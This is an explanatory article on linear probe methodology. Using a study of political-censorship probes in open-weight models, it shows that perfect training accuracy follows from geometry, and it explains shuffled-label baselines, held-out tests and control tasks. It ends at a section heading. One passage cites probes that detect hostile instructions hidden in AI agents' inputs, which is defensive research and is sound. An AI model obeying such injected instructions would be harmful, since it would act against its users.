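# Why perfect probe accuracy proves little: null categories, shuffled labels and held-out category tests

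## What a linear probe is and what its accuracy is supposed to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information those activations hold. The network stays unchanged while the probe is trained. If a probe accurately predicts from a language model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, or whether a request is harmful, researchers often cite its accuracy as evidence that the model "represents" tense or harm.

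The earliest probing studies listed in Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), date from 2015. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, puts the method's most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued the linguistic information they could read out of model activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Safety researchers have since used probes to look for properties such as dishonesty, harmfulness and political sensitivity. The survey cautions that finding information inside a network does not settle what we can conclude from its presence, and this applies to both the linguistic and the safety research.

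### Hidden states, probes and two kinds of accuracy

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer produces one vector of numbers for each token. That vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, and the number of entries in it is its dimension, d. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, d is 4,096.

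To probe for a property of a whole prompt, a researcher has to choose one token's state to represent it, usually the last token's. In the models discussed here, a token's state can depend only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes the first word of its reply from that position.

A linear probe multiplies each of the d numbers in a hidden state h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. The resulting score is w · h + b, where w is the list of weights. The probe assigns the state to one class if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. Geometrically, the boundary between the classes is flat (a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3, a hyperplane if d is larger), and the probe classifies each state by the side it falls on. The weights also define the direction in the space of hidden states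 in which the score rises fastest.

In an invented example, d is 2 and the probe is meant to distinguish past tense from present. A researcher fits it on four sentences, leaving out two others, and gets weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0. The score is therefore the first number minus the second.

| Sentence | Role | Hidden state | True tense | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
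| She walked home | fitting | (3, 1) | past | 2 | past |
| They sold the car | fitting | (4, 2) | past | 2 | past |
| She walks home | fitting | (1, 2) | present | −1 | present |
| They sell the car | fitting | (0, 3) | present | −3 | present |
| He wrote a letter | held out | (3, 2) | past | 1 | past |
| He writes a letter | held out | (2, 1) | present | 1 | past (wrong) |

Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the sentences used to fit the probe, here four out of four, or 100 percent. Held-out accuracy is the share on the sentences kept back, here one out of two, which is what tossing a coin would give on average. A paper that reported only training accuracy would make the probe seem much better at identifying tense than the held-out result suggests.

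A more flexible classifier would often score higher than a linear one. The usual reason for choosing a linear one anyway is that a flexible classifier may learn a feature that the network never uses, whereas a linear one can only read what is already there in simple form. Belinkov traces this argument to work by Hupkes and colleagues. Pimentel and colleagues, whom Belinkov also reviews, argue that anyone who wants to know how much information the states hold should use the most powerful probe available. Safety researchers mostly follow the first argument, because they want to know what the model itself has made easy to read.

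Even a linear probe's accuracy depends on the probe and the set of examples as well as the model, and Belinkov's formal definition of the method lists all three. He gives a hypothetical result of 87.8 and points out that nobody can tell from the number alone whether it is high or low. A score of 100 seems to avoid this problem because no score can be higher.

### Frank's study

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tests whether it does escape, as part of a study of political censorship in language models from Chinese laboratories. Asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, some of these models refuse, some give the Chinese government's version and some answer plainly. Frank wanted to find where inside the model this policy is located. He distinguishes detection, meaning that the hidden states register a sensitive subject, from routing, meaning whatever turns that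 detection into a refusal, a slanted answer or a factual one. Probes provide evidence about detection, so he had to decide early how much a high probe score proves.

He compared how nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect) answer political questions. Four are Qwen models from Alibaba, two are GLM models from Zhipu, and the other three are from DeepSeek, OpenBMB and Microsoft. The Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, is the Western control. Some of the analyses also use Yi-1.5-9B, which is not in that comparison.

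For the probes Frank wrote 24 politically sensitive prompts on six topics and 24 matched control prompts. He ran all 48 through a model and recorded the last token's hidden state, which gave him 48 vectors for any one layer. On these he fitted a ridge classifier, a common kind of linear probe. It codes the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1 and looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

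Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part measures how far the scores fall from the correct codes. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to rely heavily on a few quirks of the data. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Frank set it to 1. He then scored each probe on the same 48 prompts he had fitted it to, so the figure is a training accuracy, as defined in the table above.

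The probes for political content reached 100 percent accuracy in every model, but so did probes for unrelated pairs of topics, and probes fitted on shuffled labels could as well. Frank concludes that training accuracy is no evidence of a special political representation, and that the informative test is whether a probe recognises a category left out of its training.

The probe was deliberately scored on its training prompts. Frank maintains that most published probe studies report only this figure. That seems harsh on the older linguistic work, which normally used a separate test set, but it is a fair warning for safety research, where researchers often have only a few dozen hand-written prompts.

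The study is a preprint by a single author, Frank, who works at a company, MACE AI. Frank posted it on 20 March 2026 and first revised it on 14 April. The revision has some inconsistencies. For instance, it describes a rise from 3 to 7 refusals among 48 prompts as a change in a single prompt. As of October 2026, no independent replication is known. Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looks for the components that turn detection into refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, but it is not an independent check because it has the same author.

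Frank is fairly open about how unreliable small samples are. An early screen of model behaviour with 8 prompts per condition suggested strong political discrimination in 14 models. With 32 prompts per condition, only four strong cases remained, and one model's gap fell from 88 percentage points to 9. His measurements of particular models therefore deserve some caution until someone repeats them. His central point about training accuracy depends much less on trusting him, because it follows largely from geometry and anyone with a downloaded model can check it in an afternoon.

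### Four claims that lean on one number

Belinkov found that authors had taken good probing performance to show the quality of a model's representations, or the readability of the information in them, or its extractability, often without defining any of these terms. Some went further and took it to show how the model does its job. In the political case, a reader who meets the figure of 100 percent could take it as support for any of four statements:

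- **Difference:** the model's hidden states differ between these 24 prompts and those 24.
- **Generality:** the states carry a general concept of political sensitivity, which also covers topics outside the set.
- **Origin:** alignment training put the concept there. (Alignment training is the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds, after the model has learned to predict text.)
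- **Use:** the concept affects what the model does when someone asks it a political question.

A perfect training score means that a flat boundary sorts all 48 states correctly, so the two groups of states must differ. We learn very little from this, because the prompts were different texts to begin with, and a model could hardly continue different texts sensibly if it turned them into indistinguishable states. The score also doesn't show which difference the probe has picked up. It may be political sensitivity, but it may equally be Chinese place names or some habit of phrasing in one of the two lists.

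Showing that a probe is general takes more evidence, because a probe can classify prompts on six topics correctly without detecting anything the topics share. With enough weights, it can use some to detect features specific to Tiananmen prompts, others to detect features specific to Hong Kong prompts, and so on for each topic. Such a probe would classify all 48 prompts correctly but fail on a seventh topic. Training accuracy doesn't distinguish it from a probe that has found something common to all six, so Frank also fitted probes with a whole topic left out.

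Safety papers slip most easily into the claim about origin, since the models they study have nearly always been through alignment training. Supporting that claim would require probing the same model before and after the training, or at least comparing it with a model that never had it. Frank's set allows a rough comparison of the second kind. Phi-4-mini comes from Microsoft and, on his account, has no routing for Chinese political censorship, yet its probe reaches 100 percent accuracy like all the others. Phi-4-mini also differs from the Chinese models in many other ways, so the comparison could not prove much about what censorship training does. It does show that the score is not evidence of that training, because a model without the training gets the same score.

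Older results make this unsurprising. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from untrained networks with random weights. He also describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, making the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' states. A model's states can contain information because it was in the input and nothing removed it.

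Frank reports one measure that differs between models even though accuracy does not. He computed the direction that separates political from control prompts, then recomputed it many times on random resamples of the 48 prompts and measured how closely the results agreed with the original, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Agreement was above 0.95 from layer 12 onwards for Qwen3-8B, and between 0.58 and 0.83 for Phi-4-mini. He takes this as a sign that training has sharpened the direction in models that censor. But GLM-4 does not fit this pattern well. It comes from a Chinese laboratory and refused more of his political prompts than Phi-4-mini did (10.4 against 6.3 percent), yet its agreement was only 0.55 to 0.80.

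Frank proposes that any study claiming a model "encodes" a concept should state how far its evidence goes on a four-step scale: separating the training prompts, recognising a held-out category, changing the model's behaviour by intervening on the direction, and analysing how the model fails under that intervention. The scale is useful, but it has no step for identifying where the concept came from. Researchers could complete all four steps and still not know whether alignment training or ordinary pretraining on web text had produced it.

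Most people outside the field will take "the model represents something" to mean that the model uses it. Probe accuracy doesn't show this, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe after the model, and training the probe doesn't test what the model does with the information. The probe finds a correlation between hidden states and labels, but the model's later layers may not use whatever the probe relies on. The evidence Belinkov collects is mixed. Tamkin and colleagues found that the features on which probes scored well were not always the ones that mattered when they trained the model further on the same task. Lovering and colleagues found that models tended to act in line with a property when it was easy to extract, though they measured ease of extraction by how compactly a probe can encode the labels, not by plain accuracy.

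In Frank's example, Yi-1.5-9B, probes identify political content with high accuracy, yet the model refused none of the political prompts in English and 6.2 percent in Chinese. Frank takes this as a clear case of a model that detects political content but does not act on it. The case is a little less clear than he suggests, because his evidence is a refusal rate, and he argues in the same paper that refusal rates miss models that give slanted answers. His table of slant scores does not include Yi. Still, the example is enough to show that a high probe score does not establish censorship, because the refusals that the score was supposed to explain are almost entirely missing.

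## Why a probe with few prompts and many dimensions always reaches 100 percent

Frank's perfect scores come from fitting a flat boundary to 48 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and have very little to do with politics or language models. The reason is easiest to see in two dimensions.

Three points on a sheet of paper can be labeled "political" or "control" in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. If the points don't all lie on one line, then for each of the 8 labelings some straight line puts the political points on one side and the controls on the other. A perfect score on three such points is therefore no evidence about the labels, because labels assigned by coin toss can be separated perfectly too.

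With a fourth point, a line can still separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two exceptions are those in which the inner point's label differs from the label shared by the outer three.

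### Cover's counting theorem

Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. Let n be the number of prompts and m = d + 1 the number of quantities a linear probe can adjust, which are its d weights and the constant b. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

C(n, m) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose m−1)]

where (a choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of a, and is zero if k is larger than a. Four points in the plane have n = 4 and m = 3, which gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

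Textbook versions, such as the one in Mehlig's lecture notes *Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), cover only boundaries through the origin and set m to the dimension d. A probe with a constant term b needs m = d + 1. Adding an entry of 1 to every hidden state turns b into an ordinary weight, and the boundary then passes through the origin of a space with d + 1 dimensions.

The proof given by Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. Any boundary that separates the old points puts the new point on one side or the other, so each separable labelling of the old points produces at least one for the larger set. It produces two if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on whichever side we like. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one adjustable quantity, so C(n, m − 1) labellings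 allow it, and

C(n+1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m−1)

Going from three points to four in the plane gives 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings. Repeating this step down to a single point, which has two labellings, gives the full formula.

The theorem's only condition is that the points are in general position. In the plane, this means that no three points lie on a line. For 48 hidden states in 4,096 dimensions, it means that no state equals a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Points with a little independent random variation in every dimension practically always satisfy this condition.

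The condition for perfect separation doesn't depend on what the prompts mean, so a probe would also perfectly separate two random halves of one list of recipes. Frank mostly describes perfect separation as easy for "semantically distinct" categories, which understates his point.

### 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions

With n = 48 and m = 4,097, the sum in Cover's formula includes every possible term and comes to 2^48, or about 281 trillion, which is the total number of possible labellings. About 32 trillion of them split the prompts into 24 and 24, including the split into political and control prompts. Simple algebra gives the same answer, because a probe that reproduces all the labels exactly has to satisfy 48 equations with 4,097 unknowns.

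Frank reports a ratio of prompts to dimensions of 0.012 for Qwen3-8B. Two of his other models have hidden states with fewer dimensions (3,584 in DeepSeek-R1-7B and 3,072 in Phi-4-mini), but the ratio stays below 0.02. His unrelated topic pairs had only 16 prompts each, so they were even easier for a probe to separate.

A linear probe can separate every possible labelling of up to 4,097 prompts in general position. Beyond that, the share of labellings it can separate falls, and as Mehlig points out, it is exactly half at twice that number, 8,194 prompts. In high dimensions, the share drops sharply around this point. Orhan gives a normal approximation to Cover's formula, under which random labels are separable about 98 percent of the time at 8,000 prompts and about 1 percent of the time at 8,400. Physicists reached the same threshold of two points per dimension by other methods. *Injectivity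 of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024) reports that mathematicians have since proved it rigorously for the random-data model that the physicists used.

So a researcher with a 4,096-dimensional model would need more than 8,000 prompts before a perfectly separating boundary became surprising in itself.

### Why a ridge classifier still gets the signs right

Cover's theorem guarantees that a separating boundary exists, but not that a particular training method will find one. Frank's ridge classifier fits its scores to the class codes +1 and −1, and its penalty on large weights keeps the scores from matching those codes exactly. But accuracy depends only on the sign of each score, so a score of 0.6 counts the same as a score of 1.

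The formula in Frank's paper codes the classes as 0 and 1 and has no constant term, unlike scikit-learn's *RidgeClassifier*, which he used. Anyone who implements the formula as printed has to use a cut-off other than zero.

To see what the penalty does, first subtract the average hidden state from all 48. Because the labels are balanced, the constant then drops out. Let H be the matrix with the centred states as its rows and y the list of labels. The sum that the probe minimizes becomes ‖y − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖², and at the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero:

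Hᵀ(y − Hw) = λw

The left side is a weighted sum of hidden states, so w must be one as well. We can write w = Hᵀa, where a is a list of 48 numbers, one per prompt. Substituting this gives (K + λI)a = y, where K = HHᵀ, and the scores on the training prompts are

ŷ = K(K + λI)⁻¹y

K is a 48 × 48 matrix, and each entry is the inner product of two hidden states. The 4,096 individual weights no longer appear in the calculation, and the training scores depend on the 48 states only through these inner products.

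K has 48 eigenvectors, which are patterns of 48 numbers that K only rescales, each by its own factor s (the eigenvalue). A large s means the hidden states differ strongly along that pattern. Any labelling is a sum of these patterns, and the ridge probe multiplies each one by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, a pattern with s = 99 keeps 99 percent of its size, one with s = 1 keeps half, and one with s = 0.01 keeps 1 percent.

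The simplest case is a set of states at right angles to one another, all with the same squared length s. If the labels are balanced, each score is the correct label times s/(s + λ). When s is 9 and λ is 1, every score is +0.9 or −0.9. When λ is 1,000, the scores shrink to about +0.009 or −0.009, but their signs are still correct, so training accuracy is still 100 percent. The same is true for every balanced shuffle of the labels.

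Real hidden states overlap, so some patterns shrink more than others, but the errors in the scores are still bounded. The vector of these errors has length at most √48 × λ/(s + λ), where s is now the smallest eigenvalue, excluding the zero that centring always creates. A wrong sign requires an error of at least 1 on some prompt. With λ = 1, that cannot happen for any balanced labelling if the smallest eigenvalue is above about 5.9, which is a modest requirement when the states have squared lengths in the hundreds and point in varied directions.

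### When separability fails

If the smallest eigenvalue is tiny, a ridge probe can miss a boundary that exists. In an invented example, four states in two dimensions differ a lot in the first coordinate and very little in the second.

| Hidden state | Label | Score with λ = 0.01 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | +1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| (−1, 0.1) | +1 | 0.33 | −0.29 (wrong) |
| (−1, −0.1) | −1 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
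| (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

The probe needs a large weight on the second number to classify the second state correctly. A penalty of 1 keeps that weight too small, so accuracy drops to three out of four. As the penalty λ grows, the probe turns into a comparison of each state with the two class averages. That comparison is often enough to separate real labels, whose averages tend to differ, but it works much less often for random labels.

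Duplicate prompts can make 100 percent accuracy impossible. If two prompts have the same hidden state and opposite labels, no classifier can get both right. With one duplicated pair among 48 prompts, a balanced shuffle gives the pair opposite labels 51 percent of the time, and the best possible training accuracy is then 47 out of 48. Close paraphrases approach this case. If two states are a distance of 1 apart, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.5.

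The states may also vary in far fewer directions than the model's nominal dimension, in which case Cover's formula applies with the smaller number. If 48 states varied in only 23 dimensions, half of all labellings would be separable. With only 10 dimensions, about one labelling in 20,000 would be.

Researchers can deliberately reduce the number of dimensions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control in which a random matrix compresses each hidden state to 64 features before the probe is trained. The control is meant to measure how much information survives, but the compression also raises the ratio of prompts to dimensions. With 64 features, a probe could still have separated Frank's 48 prompts under any labelling, since that many features are enough for up to 65 prompts.

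Identical states are most likely in the earliest layers. A token enters the model as the same vector wherever it occurs, and it takes in information about earlier tokens only as it passes through the layers. If every prompt ends in a question mark, or in the same marker added by the chat software, all the last-token states are identical at the start, and the probe can do no better than 50 percent on balanced labels.

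This may explain why, in Qwen3-8B, the real labels reach 100 percent at all 12 layers Frank probed, but shuffled labels do so only from layer 3 onward. Frank gives no reason for the difference, so the explanation here is inference. In the first layers, the last token has probably absorbed only a little of the preceding text, so the states differ strongly along a few patterns and weakly along the rest. The real labels can succeed if the contrast between political and control prompts is among the strong patterns. A random labelling is spread over all the patterns, and a penalty of 1 removes the part that falls on the weak ones.

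A few identical states within one class could explain why the shuffled labels fell short, since only shuffling would give those states different labels. If all the states were identical, the real labels would have failed too. The exception may also be limited to layer 0, because Frank sampled layers at even intervals and the ones he names for this model are multiples of three. If the shuffled labels reached 100 percent after refitting the early probes with a much smaller penalty, the penalty was to blame. If they still fell short, some of the states are probably identical.

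### What more prompts change

With enough prompts, training accuracy does become informative. For a ridge probe the change starts earlier than Cover's threshold, because the probe minimizes squared error and not the number of mistakes. Once n exceeds m, and if the penalty is negligible, each prompt's own label supplies on average a share m/n of its score. The other labels, being random, add noise with variance (m/n)(1 − m/n). From these two quantities we can estimate how well the probe would do on labels that mean nothing, here for d = 4,096:

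| Prompts | Prompts per adjustable quantity | Chance that a boundary separates random labels | Ridge training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 4,097 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 1.95 | 98% | 85% |
| 8,194 | 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 8,400 | 2.05 | 1% | 84% |
| 40,970 | 10 | practically 0% | 63% |
| 190,491 | 46 | practically 0% | 56% |

The last row matches a real study, in which Tam (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish Republican from Democratic text, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 the probe had an AUROC of 0.945. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) By the estimate used in the table, a probe trained on random labels would have an AUROC of about 0.58 even on its training tweets, so memorizing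 individual tweets cannot account for Tam's result.

The tweets come from a few hundred politicians, far fewer than the number of dimensions. If a hidden state reveals who wrote a tweet, a probe could partly memorize authors, so the ratio should use the number of independent examples.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses information theory to reach the large-sample conclusion. A probe's weights can store a limited number of bits, while n coin-toss labels contain n bits, so the best expected training accuracy on random labels approaches 50 percent as n grows. High training accuracy on a large enough sample is therefore evidence that the labels are related to the hidden states.

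The reasoning is sound, but the bound it gives is loose. If we count 32 bits for each of 4,097 weights, a bound of this kind only drops below 100 percent at around 180,000 examples, far more than a ridge probe can memorize. The paper also concludes that the model's parameters must contain information about the labels, which doesn't follow so easily, given how well probes can do on untrained networks.

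More data also helps on prompts the probe has never seen. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies a textbook generalization bound, which limits how far a fitted probe's accuracy on new data can fall below that of the best possible probe. This limit shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many examples halve it.

However, their worked figures are much too optimistic. They state that 40,000 examples are enough to get within 5 percentage points at 4,096 dimensions, but they count the possible probes as 2^32 × (d + 1). Each weight can take 2^32 values independently of the others, so the correct count is (2^32)^(d + 1), which raises the requirement to about 73 million examples.

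Nobody collects 73 million examples for a probe, because that many aren't needed. *Curse of dimensionality*, a 37steps blog post on pattern recognition, describes bounds like this as very pessimistic and objects that the theory treats all labellings as equally probable. Strictly speaking, the theory covers the worst case, but the objection holds in practice because the labels researchers care about usually follow some regularity in the data. A probe can learn a strong regularity from far fewer examples than the guarantee requires.

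### A concept can be present when the score is uninformative

Frank's perfect scores are no evidence against a general concept of political sensitivity either, because a probe on 48 prompts would reach 100 percent whether or not that concept existed. Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that it existed before seeing the scores should still think so afterwards.

A simplified model makes the difference concrete. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of two parts. One is a shared part, +c for political prompts and −c for controls. The other is peculiar to the prompt, has a squared length of 100, and is at right angles to c and to the peculiar parts of all other prompts. In the first version of the model, c has a squared length of 1, so the concept is real but accounts for only 1 percent of each state. In the second version c is zero and there is no concept at all. With 48 prompts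 and λ = 1, the ridge formula gives these scores for a political prompt:

| | Prompt used in fitting | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.993 | 0.32 |
| Concept absent | 0.990 | 0 |

Training accuracy is 100 percent in both versions, and the scores behind it are almost the same. The versions differ on the new prompt. The probe's weights are a weighted sum of the training states, in which the shared part adds up over all 48 prompts while each peculiar part occurs only once. A small shared part can therefore determine the probe's answer on a new prompt. Without a shared part, the score is zero, or in real data a small random number that has the right sign half the time. Frank's 48 prompts can still provide evidence about the concept, as long as some of them are left out of the fitting.

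## Running a shuffled-label baseline and reading it

After holding some prompts out of the fitting, a researcher needs to know what a probe would score on them if the labels meant nothing. Even with two classes of equal size, that score can be well away from 50 percent, because it also depends on how the researcher split the data, how similar the prompts are and how many layers they tried. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis is safer than assuming 50 percent. The scores from many such runs form the permutation baseline.

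### The procedure

1. Decide which unit has a label of its own. Often this is the single prompt. If twenty prompts come from one conversation and share its label, it is the conversation.
2. Shuffle the labels across those units. Where the design has matched pairs or groups, shuffle only within them.
3. Refit everything that depended on the labels the first time, including the choice of penalty and layer.
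4. Score the refitted probe in the same way as the real one.
5. Repeat this, say, 200 times, and count the shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as good) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the labels have nothing to do with the hidden states, the real labelling is just one more random labelling. Together with the 200 shuffles it gives 201 scores, each equally likely to be the highest. The probability that the real labels beat every shuffle by luck is therefore at most 1/201, or about 0.005, which is also the smallest p-value 200 shuffles can give. With 100 shuffles the minimum is 0.0099, and with a single shuffle it is 0.5. The 1s in the formula count the real labelling itself. Without them p could be zero, which no finite number of random shuffles can justify. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same formula,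 taken from a 2010 paper by Phipson and Smyth, to compare probe directions with random ones.

The rule about pairs applies to Frank's 24 pairs of political and control prompts. A coin toss for each pair can decide whether to swap its two labels, which allows 2^24 (about 17 million) different shuffles. Swapping within pairs matters when the two prompts in a pair have similar wording and only one of them is in the training part. The probe has then learned the opposite label for a very similar text, so it tends to get the held-out prompt wrong. Swapping within pairs keeps this disadvantage in every shuffle. Free shuffling gives the two prompts opposite labels only 51 percent of the time, which mostly removes the disadvantage and makes the baseline unfairly high for comparison with the real labels. Keeping both prompts of a pair in the same part of the data avoids the problem.

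A researcher who reports the best layer for the real labels should compare it with the best layer from each shuffle, because choosing the best layer raises the score even when there is nothing to find. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that distinguish correct from incorrect medical answers, for four models and four styles of writing. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style and reached 0.622 in one of them. With the real labels, the probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, so they pass this comparison too.

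The alternative is to fix a single score in advance. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a probe-based test of whether a model saw a benchmark during training, does this, so it needs no correction across layers. It does recommend correcting the p-values when someone tests several models or benchmarks.

Researchers differ over which labels to shuffle. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shuffles only the training labels, refits with the same compression and ridge penalty as in the main experiment, and scores the result against the true labels of a separate test set. With one fixed split, this works as well as shuffling all the labels. In cross-validation, where each prompt is in the test set at some point, the researcher should shuffle the whole list once per run and then run all the folds.

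Refitting a ridge probe on hundreds of label shuffles takes very little compute. The probe's training scores are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the hidden states and the penalty, so the matrix can be computed once and reused for every shuffle. *Excess Separability* applies the same method to held-out predictions, and puts the shuffling time at a few seconds on a laptop for 2,000 examples, 24 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles. Logistic probes lack this shortcut and have to be refitted for each shuffle.

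### The same shuffle on two scores

Frank shuffled his labels 200 times and scored the resulting probes by training accuracy and by six-fold stratified cross-validation. Cross-validation here divides the 48 prompts into six groups with equal shares of political and control prompts, then fits the probe on five groups and tests it on the sixth, repeating until each group has been the test set once.

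| Score | Shuffled labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy (Qwen3-8B, layer 3 onward) | 100% | 100% |
| Six-fold cross-validation | about 50% | 73–100% across eight models |

On training accuracy, all 200 shuffles tie with the real labels, so p = (1 + 200)/(1 + 200) = 1, the least significant result possible. Any concept would give the same result, because a flat boundary can separate practically any labelling of so few prompts.

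In cross-validation, the probe can still memorize the 40 prompts it was fitted on, but with random labels this doesn't help it classify the eight test prompts, because one prompt's label is unrelated to another's. The true labels help only if held-out political prompts have hidden states more like those of other political prompts than like those of the controls.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) studies probes that detect hostile instructions hidden in what computer-operating AI agents see. A probe with 107,520 inputs, trained on shuffled labels, separated the training data perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but scored near chance on the test data (0.492). This is a useful sanity check, but the two scores seem to come from a single shuffle, in which case they cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

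The lowest score in Frank's cross-validation, 73 percent, means about 35 correct answers out of 48. Random guessing would do that well about once in a thousand tries, but shuffled cross-validation scores usually vary more than random guesses because the same prompts help to train most of the folds. If the 73 percent is the best score from the dozen or so layers Frank probed, the shuffled baseline should also be the best of twelve. That baseline would average about 62 percent if the layers were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. Frank's main text gives the shuffled scores only as about 50 percent. Knowing their spread would help to show how strong the evidence from the weakest models is, though there is little doubt about the models near 100 percent.

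The shuffled-label baseline shows only that the labels and the states are related. That isn't enough to support Frank's explanation that the probe succeeds on the true labels because of a general concept of political sensitivity. Stratified folds balance the classes but not the topics, so the training set can contain other Tiananmen prompts when one is held out, and the probe may only be recognizing the topic.

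### Why held-out scores can fall below 50 percent

With small samples, a probe that has learned nothing useful can score far below chance. For example, we might have four prompts, two political (+1) and two control (−1), whose hidden states have the same length and are all at right angles to one another, so that no state holds any information about the others. We fit a ridge probe to three of the prompts and test it on the fourth.

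If the left-out prompt is political, the remaining labels are +1, −1 and −1, which average −1/3. The weights add nothing to the left-out prompt's score, because its state is at right angles to every training state. The score is therefore just the constant b, which is −1/3, so the probe wrongly labels the prompt "control". If we leave out a control prompt instead, the score is +1/3 and the probe is wrong again, so it misclassifies all four prompts.

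Leaving out a prompt puts its class in the minority among the rest. A probe with no other signal predicts the majority class, so it gets the left-out prompt wrong without having found a reversed concept of politics. With 48 prompts, the average label shifts by only 1/47, but that is enough to decide the prediction if the states contribute nothing. Stratified folds remove this bias, provided the researcher stratifies each shuffled run by its shuffled labels.

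Even in a balanced split, an accidental pattern in the training set tends to appear in reverse in the test set, because both are drawn from the same fixed set of prompts. Suppose 12 of the 48 prompts mention a date, 6 of them political and 6 control, so that dates do not predict the label overall. If two dated control prompts land in the test set and no dated political ones do, the training set has six dated political prompts and four dated controls. The probe may learn that a date suggests politics, and then get both dated test prompts wrong. Such accidents matter less in a large dataset, and a fresh test set written independently of the original dataset does not have this problem.

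A researcher should therefore compare held-out scores with shuffled-label scores rather than with 50 percent. In the four-prompt example, every balanced shuffle also scores 0, so two correct answers would be above the baseline. However, four prompts allow only six balanced labellings, which are too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling each label separately does not detect memorization of items that appear in both training and test data. This overlap was usual in older linguistic work, where probes labelled individual words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline for this kind of memorization.

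Hewitt and Liang's main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn at roughly the tags' real frequencies, and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only do well by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. Because words recur, the memorized tags also work on held-out sentences, up to a ceiling set mainly by the share of test words that appeared in training. If Hewitt and Liang had given each occurrence of a word its own random tag, the held-out score would have been near chance however well the probe memorized words.

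Selectivity is real accuracy minus control accuracy. The figures below are percentages for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The multilayer probes have one layer of nonlinear units between the hidden state and the answer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

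The large multilayer probe beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control task, where the tags are random. Even the linear probe scores 71.2 percent on random tags. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe did slightly better on the control (93.0) than on real grammar (92.3). Hewitt and Liang conclude that small gains from a more complex probe may reflect the probe's own capacity. Dropout, a common method of restraining probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity, but very small hidden layers did.

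Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, because the probe has to recognize the word in them. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this when they compared layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to decode from the first layer.

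Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained probes on random tags assigned by word, as before, then repeated the experiment with the model's parameters reset to random values. Control accuracy fell from 48.8 to 35.8 percent for a linear probe and from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for a multilayer probe. The probes and the task were the same, so the difference must come from the hidden states. They also tried prompting the model to produce the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, which suggests that it learns a lot on its own, but on the reset model it barely beat always guessing the most common tag. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states. Across layers or models, it mixes how well the states support the real task with how well they support learning random tags,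 and it has no threshold comparable to a p-value.

Prompts repeat topics the way text repeats words, so someone checking Frank's cross-validation could give each political topic a random label, the same for all its prompts, and run the same six folds. A high score would mean that recognizing topics is enough to do well in those folds.

### Shuffling whole sequences and whole participants

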